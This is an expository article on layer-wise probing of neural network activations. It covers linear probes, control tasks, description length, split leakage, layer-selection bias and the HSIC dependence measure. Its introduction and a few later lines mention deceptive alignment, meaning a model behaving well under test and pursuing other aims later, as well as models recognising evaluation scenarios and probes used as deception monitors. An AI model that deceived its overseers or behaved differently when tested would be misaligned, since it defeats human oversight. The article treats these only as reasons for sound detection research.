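# Layer-wise probing of neural network representations for labelled properties

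## What does it mean to probe a network layer by layer?

Layer-wise probing measures how closely a neural network's internal numbers track some property of its input. A researcher collects inputs and labels each one for the property, such as whether a statement is true or false, or whether a request is harmful or harmless. The researcher then runs the network on these inputs and records the numbers it computes at each layer, or successive stage of processing. For each layer, the researcher trains a very simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from that layer's numbers alone, then plots the probe's score against the layer's depth.

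The idea of placing a probe at every layer goes back to Alain and Bengio's work on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compare probes to thermometers, which measure temperature in many places at once without changing the object. Unlike a thermometer, a probe has trainable parts of its own. Language researchers had already fitted classifiers to network representations in 2015, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Neuroscientists were decoding brain scans in essentially the same way by 2006, as Keller and Eisenmann point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

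Safety researchers adopted probing because they can learn only so much from a model's answers. Barez and colleagues argue that training on human feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test and pursues something else later. If the network's internal numbers carry a trace of the deception, a probe might detect it even when the answer looks innocent. Keller and Eisenmann mention a more everyday use, filtering lies and false statements. Probes also take little compute to run, since the network computes the numbers anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several designs for Google's Gemini models.

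### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes all the vectors through a stack of blocks, called layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from one token's vector to another's, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat", whose vector might start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

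Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The vector that leaves layer 20 is therefore the original embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each part of the layer uses it.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel through which all layers exchange information but which does no processing itself. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but stays the same across layers within a model, so a probe of the same size fits at every layer. In one of Alain and Bengio's image networks, by contrast,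 the number of features varied from about 4,000 to 426,320 depending on the layer, so they kept a random 1,000 at each point.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for one input and, in a language model, at a given token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations. Most studies keep only the final token's activation at each layer. In a decoder-only model, the type behind most chat assistants, attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at the third token cannot contain anything about the fourth, and only the final position has access to the whole text. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the model also produces the next token from the state at this position. A property that bears on what the model will write next should therefore leave some trace there, even though the final token itself may be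 uninformative. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), it is generally a punctuation mark.

### From labelled texts to a depth profile

Diera and Scherp's (2026) study of word meaning, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, shows the full procedure. They drew 1,000 word pairs from the lexical database WordNet for each of four relations (synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms) and added 1,000 unrelated pairs, giving the label five values. They put 80% of the pairs in a training set and 20% in a test set, with no word occurring in both. After this split, they placed each pair in three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", which gave 15,000 inputs.

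The next step is to run the model with its weights frozen, so that training the probe doesn't change them. Training a probe takes many passes over the data, so researchers usually save the activations to disk and run the network only once on each input. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through their network but read 6,000 a second from saved files. Diera and Scherp averaged the activations over all tokens of the sentence instead of using only the final token's, fitted a separate logistic-regression probe at each layer, and scored each probe on the test sentences. The curve of these scores against layer number is the depth profile.

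They also condensed each curve into four numbers: the average accuracy over all layers, the highest accuracy, the layer where it occurs, and a "centre of mass", which is the average layer number weighted by accuracy. A centre of mass near the middle is weak evidence of where the label is easiest to read. For example, if accuracy climbs steadily from 0.6 at the first layer to 0.8 at the last, the centre of mass still lies at about 52% of the depth.

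Differences in test cases and software conventions can create false peaks or dips in the curve. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) selects its samples and splits them into training and test sets once, before probing the first layer, then reuses them at every layer. Otherwise, a dip might only mean that one layer was tested on harder cases. The software matters because HuggingFace Transformers returns a list of hidden states with one more entry than the model has layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that entry 0 is the embedding and that, for Llama and Qwen2 models, the last entry has been through a final normalisation while the earlier ones are raw, so the last point on the curve is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

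### The probe and its training

For an activation h, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights with one row per label value, and b adds a constant to each row's result, giving one score z per label value. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With two label values, a single weight vector w is enough, and the probability of "true" becomes 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability of "true". If each activation has 2,560 numbers, this two-label probe has 2,561 parameters.

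Training searches for the W and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. For one example with correct label y the loss is

log(sum of exp(z) over all label values) − z for label y

The first term is a convex function of the scores, i.e. it curves upwards like a bowl, and the second is linear. The scores depend linearly on W and b. A convex function of a linear function is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions, so the loss over the whole training set is convex too. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest value, which makes probes at different layers comparable. If each probe could settle in a different local minimum, a difference between layers 10 and 11 might be an accident of optimisation. Alain and Bengio list as a drawback of probes with several layers of their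 own that their loss is no longer convex.

A convex loss may still have no minimum. If some w separates the training cases perfectly, doubling both w and b lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit as training continues. This almost always happens when activations have more dimensions than there are training cases, which is common. The probe can then fit even arbitrary training labels, so its training score is worthless as evidence and only its score on held-out cases counts.

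The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* adds the penalty α‖w‖² to the average loss. When α is above zero, there is a single best w. The probe can memorise the training set if α is too small, and real differences shrink if it is too large, so the study tunes α on a development set separate from the test cases.

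The penalty makes the scale of the activations matter. An entry that varies only between −0.01 and 0.01 needs a large weight to have any influence, so the penalty suppresses it merely because of its scale. The same α can also restrain the probe mildly at one layer and severely at another if the typical size of activations changes with depth. Researchers therefore standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They should compute both statistics on the training cases alone, as Diera and Scherp do, because including the test cases leaks a little information about them.

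### Token position, sample size and the split

The choice of token matters as well as the choice of layer. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a model represents a preference for short-term or long-term outcomes. They plotted the model's activations at the four tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The activations for short-term and long-term preferences overlapped heavily at the first token but formed cleanly separate groups at the fourth. A researcher who looked only at the first token would have concluded that the layer held much less information about the preference than it does.

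The main alternative is pooling, which combines all token positions. In mean pooling, the probe scores every token and averages the scores. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring the average activation, because a weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums. Max pooling keeps the highest value. Attention pooling, one of the options in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), learns how much weight to give each token. This makes the training problem non-convex, and the study trains three copies of the probe from different random starts and averages their scores.

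The best of these seems to depend on the task. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found max pooling worse than the last token in every case for truthfulness and sentiment, but none of its variants estimated a direction from all token positions, which may have favoured the last token. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, probed four models for whether sentences from company reports and news concern environmental, social or governance matters. The last token did best on the environmental sentences and max pooling on the other two sets. Mean pooling did best when they tested whether the score rises with the number of relevant sentences in a paragraph. Accuracy at the last token also varied by 3 to 5 percentage points across seven versions of the instruction around the sentence.

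A hard-to-notice error in preparing the text can change a probe's results. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that inserted the start-of-text marker twice. With two markers, the probe performed at chance on one Mistral model, and removing the duplicate changed both the probe's score and the layer that the procedure selected.

A probe can need fewer labels than the width of the activation suggests. Hazenoot and colleagues compared their probes with the model's yes-or-no answers. The probes matched or beat those answers in eight of twelve combinations of model and topic when trained on 100 labels, and in eleven when trained on 250.

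The split between training and test cases probably deserves the most suspicion. A random split is only sound if the cases are independent, and in most datasets they are not, because several questions concern the same person or several prompts share a template. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect on questions about scientists, using a small nonlinear network as a probe to predict whether the model's answer is right. On Llama, the probe had an AUROC (defined below; 0.5 is chance) of 0.765 when no scientist appeared in both parts, and 0.904 when the questions were split at random, with nothing else about the probe changed. A rival method based on perturbing the model moved only from 0.908 to 0.917, so the random split made the probe look almost as good as this method when it was clearly weaker.

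Leakage can also lower a score. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* consists of pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often puts one member of a pair in training and the other in the test set, and the probe then wrongly gives the test text its near-copy's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, compared with 0.56 when the split kept pairs together. A leaky split can therefore distort how accuracy varies across layers as well as its overall level. It is safer to split by whatever the cases share, such as a person, pair, template or topic.

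### Scores and bits

A probe outputs a probability, and a threshold turns it into a yes-or-no prediction. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. For a balanced binary label, where half the cases are positive, guessing gives 50%. Accuracy can be misleading on unbalanced data, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the probe wrongly flags at the chosen threshold. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the probe flags 90 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 92.5% and its false positive rate is 5%. A stricter threshold would lower the false positive rate but miss more harmful requests.

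AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it depends only on how the cases are ranked, it can be high even when the classifications are mediocre. In the yes-or-no answers that Hazenoot and colleagues collected on environmental sentences, Gemma-4-31B-it and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same AUROC, 0.973 and 0.969, but accuracies of 0.930 and 0.864. Llama ranked the sentences about as well, but the fixed threshold was apparently less suited to its scores.

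Accuracy and AUROC describe a particular probe, but information theory supplies two quantities that do not depend on a probe. The first is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum, over all values of the label, of each value's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. A balanced binary label has an entropy of exactly one bit. If 90% of the cases share one value, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because the label is easier to predict. Alain and Bengio use the example of a photograph of the savannah that may or may not contain a lion. The image file holds a great many bits, but whether it shows a lion is at most one bit of information.

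The mutual information between a label and an activation is the entropy of the label minus the entropy that remains once the activation is known. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit if the activation fully determines a balanced binary label. Suppose a linear probe predicts such a label with 90% accuracy on new cases, for both values of the label. Given the probe's prediction, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activation carries at least 0.53 bits about the label. It may carry the full bit, because mutual information includes whatever any calculation could recover, while a linear probe recovers only what a weighted sum can separate.

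## How can one tell whether the score reflects the representation or the probe?

A probe with hidden layers can recover more information about a label than a weighted sum can, but its score is harder to interpret. If an activation preserves enough of the input, a flexible probe with plenty of training data can learn to compute the label even if the network never did. For example, a large image classifier trained on raw pixels may detect lions very well, but that doesn't show that the pixels already represent lions in any interesting sense. Likewise, a high score at layer 12 could result from computation in the network's first 12 layers or in the probe.

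Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the score comes from the probe itself. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers. To test the probe's own ability separately, Hewitt and Liang give it a second task that the network can't have learned.

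### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, in proportion to how often the tags occur in real text, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it is labelled an adverb in every sentence. No rule of language predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise the word from the activation and memorise its tag. For words that never occurred in training, it can only guess. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

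Hewitt and Liang trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. Accuracies are in per cent and selectivity is in percentage points:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

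The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising words. A second hidden layer changed very little. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it lowered selectivity slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised it considerably.

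On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the flexible probe scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words). But the flexible probe also scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so one can't tell how much of its advantage comes from syntax in the activations.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first layer to 96.6% on its second, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag. If so, the small drop in accuracy occurs because word identity is harder to read at the second layer, and it isn't evidence that this layer represents grammar less well.

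Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, argued that this dependence on the layer is a problem for control tasks. A control task is supposed to measure what the probe can learn unaided, so its score should not depend on the network. They gave each word a random tag and probed both GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights. The same nonlinear probe scored 69.6% on the random tags with the trained network and 45.7% with the random copy.

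The two checks also ranked the methods in opposite orders. The paper's own method trains a series of vectors placed before the input and reads the label off the model's next-token prediction. On the trained GPT-2, it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests it learned the most on its own. It scored 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the nonlinear probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But its result on the random copy suggests it learned the least on its own. There it reached only 13.1% on the real tags, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the nonlinear probe reached 47.9%.

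I think the objection is valid if selectivity is meant to measure the probe alone. Selectivity compares how easily a probe can read the labelled property and the word's identity from a layer. When it falls from one layer to the next, the property may have become harder to read or the word's identity easier, so researchers should plot both accuracies as well as their difference.

Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard check and describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. Their description omits the condition that training and test cases must share something the probe can memorise. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer letter. Under cross-validation, the probe never sees the letters of the questions it is tested on, so no probe, however flexible, could beat the 25% chance level. The resulting selectivity, above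 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another, is therefore roughly the probe's accuracy above chance on the real task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) meets the condition because its training and test sets share words, so its control probe can succeed by memorising them.

A control can assign random labels to positions as well as to words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written-out reasoning and copied each into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations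 at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Averaged over 25 tasks at layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second, so position alone can't account for the real score.

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe does but not how much data it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right.

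Bob has no trained probe at first, so the two build one as they go. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if the label has K possible values. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total length of this "online code" is

L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ p₍S−1₎(block S)]

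Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, S is the number of blocks, and pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of block i+1.

For example, suppose 1,000 texts have a balanced binary label, and the labels are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. At layer A, the later blocks take 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label, so the total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 120 = 330 bits. At layer B, they take 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits per label, so the total is 100 + 90 + 120 + 120 = 430 bits. The probes end up equally good, but the one at layer B needs more examples to get there, which makes its code longer. Without a probe, the labels would take 1,000 bits.

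Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. At ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. In eight of the ten probe configurations they tried at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags, but the random tags never had the shorter description length. The random seed also changed which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy, whereas their description lengths remained clearly different.

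Those code lengths were 96 kilobits at the first layer and 115 at the second, so the first layer is better by description length and the second by selectivity. This is probably because any cue that makes the tags easier to predict, including word identity, shortens the code, while selectivity subtracts the accuracy achievable from word identity alone. A confound would also shorten the code, so a short code does not rule one out.

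### Should the probe be simple or powerful?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for a restrained probe. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between label and activation. For any probe,

mutual information ≥ entropy of the label − cross-entropy of the probe

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe narrows the gap, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activation encodes the label or the probe has learned the task, since the probe could not predict the label from the activation unless the activation contained information about it. There is also no reason, on this view, to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language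 includes knowing its words.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how hard it is to estimate the information a representation contains about a tag. They compared BERT, whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. BERT's activation should in principle identify the word, so it can't contain less information about the tag than the fastText vector does. They trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, but the estimate for BERT was still lower than the one for fastText in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to limited training data. Even a powerful probe therefore measures only what it can extract from a given number of examples.

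The bound on mutual information can also be uninformative when a probe clearly works. In *Cosine Misleads*, probes for all five models beat chance by a wide margin at one position, but the bound was zero for three of the models. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the probes for those three models made enough of them to have a higher cross-entropy than a constant guess based on the label frequencies.

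Pimentel and colleagues show that activations from which one could reconstruct a sentence contain exactly as much information about its labels as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore produce a flat depth profile across all layers where such reconstruction is possible. Finding where a label becomes easy to read requires a probe of fixed, limited power rather than the strongest one, as the notion of usable information makes explicit. Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this, recommending that future work define "ease of extraction" and granting that simple probes may reveal how a network structures its information. Their advice to use the strongest probe suits a deception monitor better, since its users care whether it catches deception in new cases, not whether its success comes from the network or the probe.

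A linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent. Comparing it with a nonlinear probe can show how much this limitation matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks trained on formal tasks such as matching brackets. At one layer of a transformer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the nonlinear one 0.969. In a differently trained model, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the nonlinear one 0.525. The nonlinear probe's lower score in the second model makes it less likely that the linear probe had missed nonlinearly encoded information.

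### Shuffled labels, random directions and untrained networks

The easiest control is to train the probe on shuffled labels and test it against the real ones. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way label describing the evidence available to a model. Average accuracy over 13 models was 0.332, almost exactly chance, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 when the probes were trained on the real labels. This result rules out some scoring errors and the possibility that label frequencies alone gave the probes an advantage.

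A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance however large it is, because shuffled labels contain no rule that carries over to new cases. A chance score on this control therefore doesn't show that the probe is too weak to learn the task. The control also can't detect near-copies of test texts in the training set, because the copies' labels are shuffled too. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) probed for concepts such as ambition and envy, and found that accuracy fell to about 50% when they randomised either the labels or the input tokens. They conclude that the probes are not themselves learning the concepts, which is more than this control can establish, though their limitations section is more cautious.

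Their other control is better evidence. They compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, so that the probe had far fewer parameters. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, accuracy on ambition was 74% with 20 parameters, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. A probe with 20 parameters can hardly memorise the roughly 8,300 training examples, yet it kept more than half of the full probe's margin over chance. But a small probe could still be using surface cues, because the average of the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already gave 87% accuracy.

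A random projection compresses activations without being fitted to the data. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) multiplied each activation by a random matrix that reduced it to 64 numbers, then trained probes for properties such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. Probes trained on the full activations generally did better. Because the projection keeps part of the original information, the researchers rightly treat it as a test of compression and use shuffled labels as their chance baseline.

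A random direction provides a baseline that requires no training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) projected activations onto random vectors to see whether they separated test scenarios from ordinary conversations. The AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models, while trained directions reached 0.7 or more. The expected AUROC of a random direction is 0.5 for any dataset, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4 and both directions are equally likely. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative than the average, since it shows that an arbitrary direction rarely separates the two sets. This result doesn't show whether the trained direction tracks evaluation or some other difference between the sets.

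Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much a probe can achieve from the input and architecture alone. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses this score as a practical floor, which can be high. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on part-of-speech tags with an untrained network and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer, although its selectivity was much lower with the untrained network (20.6 against 31.4). That network kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues reset every weight of GPT-2, which probably explains much of why their score was only 47.9%. Reports of this baseline should therefore state which weights were random.

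A randomised model is an especially useful baseline for comparing layers. Voita and Titov found that the two upper layers of a randomised ELMo gave the same description length on all seven tasks they tried, while the same layers of the trained model gave different ones. The differences between the trained layers are therefore hard to attribute to the architecture.

### Picking the best layer

Even a well-controlled probe gives a misleading result if the researcher tests it at every layer and reports only the highest test score. Suppose a model has 40 layers, none of which contains information about a balanced binary label, and the test set has 200 cases. Each layer's accuracy then has an expected value of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Each layer has about a 5.2% chance of scoring 56% or more. If the layers' errors are independent, the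 chance that at least one of the 40 does so is 1 − 0.948⁴⁰, or about 88%. The highest of 40 independent normal draws is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will score about 57.6% on average.

With 2,000 test cases, the same calculation gives 52.4%. Neighbouring layers share most of their content through the residual stream, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. If the 40 layers behaved like 10 independent ones, the expected maximum on 200 cases would be 55.4%. To measure the inflation directly, researchers can shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of the best layer. They can then compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffled runs.

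The usual remedy is to choose the layer without using the test cases. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. Nested cross-validation chooses the layer by cross-validation within each training set, then scores that choice on the cases held out from that set. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses nested cross-validation over 50 splits of 444 programming tasks. Its separate sweep over layers peaks at layer 30, but the neighbouring layers are statistically indistinguishable from it, so the exact position of the peak means little.

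The measured inflation is often small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the peak exceeded the score of a layer chosen on other data by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That study probes 12 layers in every model. Its preliminary runs probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high maximum and could have made larger models look better than they were. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias, with differences of +0.005 and −0.026 between standard and nested cross-validation, but its standard procedure used a fixed number of dimensions, which left less room for inflation. An error of 0.01 or 0.02 matters little for an AUROC of 0.9, but it matters a great deal for one of 0.54 because chance is 0.5.

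The choice of layer can also hide a probe's weakness on unfamiliar text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook style and tested them on the same kind of material in other styles. The average loss in AUROC was 0.095 with the best layer for each style, 0.080 with the single layer that did best across all styles, and 0.160 with a layer chosen on textbook data alone. The last figure applies to anyone who must choose the layer before seeing the new text.

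## How does HSIC measure the dependence between a layer and a label?

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between a layer's activations and a label without training a classifier, so the result can't be partly due to what a probe has learned. It compares pairs of inputs, and is large when pairs with similar activations also tend to have similar labels, and close to zero when the two kinds of similarity are unrelated. Like probing, HSIC can be applied at every layer to show how the relationship to the label changes with depth.

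### Two tables of similarities

A kernel is a function that takes two objects and returns a similarity score. The linear kernel is the dot product, which multiplies two activations entry by entry and adds up the results. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. A similarity function is a kernel only if it equals the dot product of two lists of features, φ(x)·φ(x′). For the linear kernel, the features are the entries of the activation. For the Gaussian kernel, the list is infinitely long, but the formula gives the dot product directly.

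For m inputs, the researcher fills an m × m table K with the similarity of every pair of activations, and a second table L with the similarity of every pair of labels. With 0/1 labels and a linear kernel, an entry of L is 1 if both inputs have label 1 and 0 otherwise.

Both tables need centring. If all activations lie far from zero in the same direction, for example, every dot product is large regardless of the labels. Centring subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole table. In matrix notation, the centred table is HKH, with H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of m ones. For a linear kernel, this has the same effect as subtracting the mean activation from every activation before taking dot products.

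The estimate of HSIC is then

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables.

Suppose each activation is a single number, and four inputs have activations 0, 1, 2, 3 and labels 0, 0, 1, 1. Subtracting the mean leaves activations of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their products make up the centred table K:

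| Activation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −2.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The centred table L holds 0.25 where two inputs share a label and −0.25 where they don't. In the table above, the entries for pairs with the same label add up to 8, and the entries for the other pairs add up to −8. The trace is therefore 0.25 × 8 + (−0.25) × (−8) = 4, and HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44.

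The sample covariance between activation and label is 2/3, and its square is 4/9, the same value as HSIC. With linear kernels, HSIC is always the sum of the squared covariances between each entry of the activation and each entry of the label.

### A binary label and the distance between class means

Most safety labels have two values, and for these the linear version of HSIC reduces to a simple formula. Let p be the share of positive cases, μ₁ the mean activation of the positive cases and μ₀ that of the negative ones. After centring, a positive label becomes 1 − p and a negative one −p. With linear kernels, the trace equals the squared length of the vector

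sum over all inputs of (centred label × activation)

The mp positive cases contribute mp(1 − p)μ₁ to this sum, and the m(1 − p) negative cases contribute −mp(1 − p)μ₀. The sum is therefore mp(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). Squaring its length and dividing by (m − 1)² gives

HSIC = (m/(m − 1))² × p²(1 − p)² × ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

The first factor is close to 1 unless the sample is small, so HSIC is approximately p²(1 − p)² times the squared distance between the class means. In the example, the means are 0.5 and 2.5 and p is one half, so the approximation gives 1/16 × 4 = 1/4. With only four inputs, the first factor is 16/9, and multiplying by it gives the exact value of 4/9.

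A depth profile of linear HSIC for a binary label is thus a plot of the squared distance between two means. The formula does not include the spread of cases around their means, although a probe's accuracy depends heavily on it. The value also depends on the balance of the labels, through the factor p²(1 − p)². This factor is 0.0625 when half the cases are positive and 0.0081 when a tenth are, so the same distance between means gives a value almost eight times smaller on the unbalanced dataset. Coding the labels as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 quadruples the value.

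The formula also connects HSIC to the logistic-regression probe. If the probe starts with zero weights and its constant b set to match the label frequencies, the gradient of its average loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). The squared length of this gradient is linear HSIC without the sample-size factor, so linear HSIC measures how steeply the loss falls at the start of training. If linear HSIC is zero, the loss is convex and therefore already at its minimum, so no logistic probe can achieve a lower loss on those cases than a constant guess. A large value means that the loss starts falling quickly, but it doesn't determine how far the loss will fall.

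### Nonlinear dependence and the population definition

Linear HSIC misses any dependence that leaves the class means equal. Take activations −1, 0, 0, 1 with labels 1, 0, 0, 1. The activation determines the label, but both class means are zero, so linear HSIC is zero too. A Gaussian kernel on the activations with σ = 1 gives 0.039. The derivation above still holds if the kernel's features φ(x) replace x, so HSIC depends on the distance between the two classes' average features. The Gaussian kernel's features include nonlinear functions of the activation, whose averages differ between the classes in this example.

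These calculations concern a sample. For the population from which the sample comes, the definition is

HSIC = E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(y, y′)] − 2 E[a(x) b(y)]

Here E is the average over random draws, (x, y) and (x′, y′) are two independent draws of an activation with its label, and k and l are the kernels for activations and labels. The function a(x) is the average similarity of x to a random activation, and b(y) is the average similarity of y to a random label. If activations and labels are independent, each of the three averages equals E[k] × E[l], so the total is E[k]E[l] + E[k]E[l] − 2E[k]E[l] = 0.

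With some kernels, HSIC can be zero even when the activation and label are dependent. This can't happen when both kernels are characteristic, meaning that no two different distributions have the same average features. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. The linear kernel generally isn't, because it captures only the mean, but it suffices for a 0/1 label, whose mean determines its distribution. Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2020), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, explain the Gaussian case by expanding the exponential as a series. The series contains every moment of the data (mean, variance and so on), and two distributions with identical moments are, under reasonable conditions, the same.

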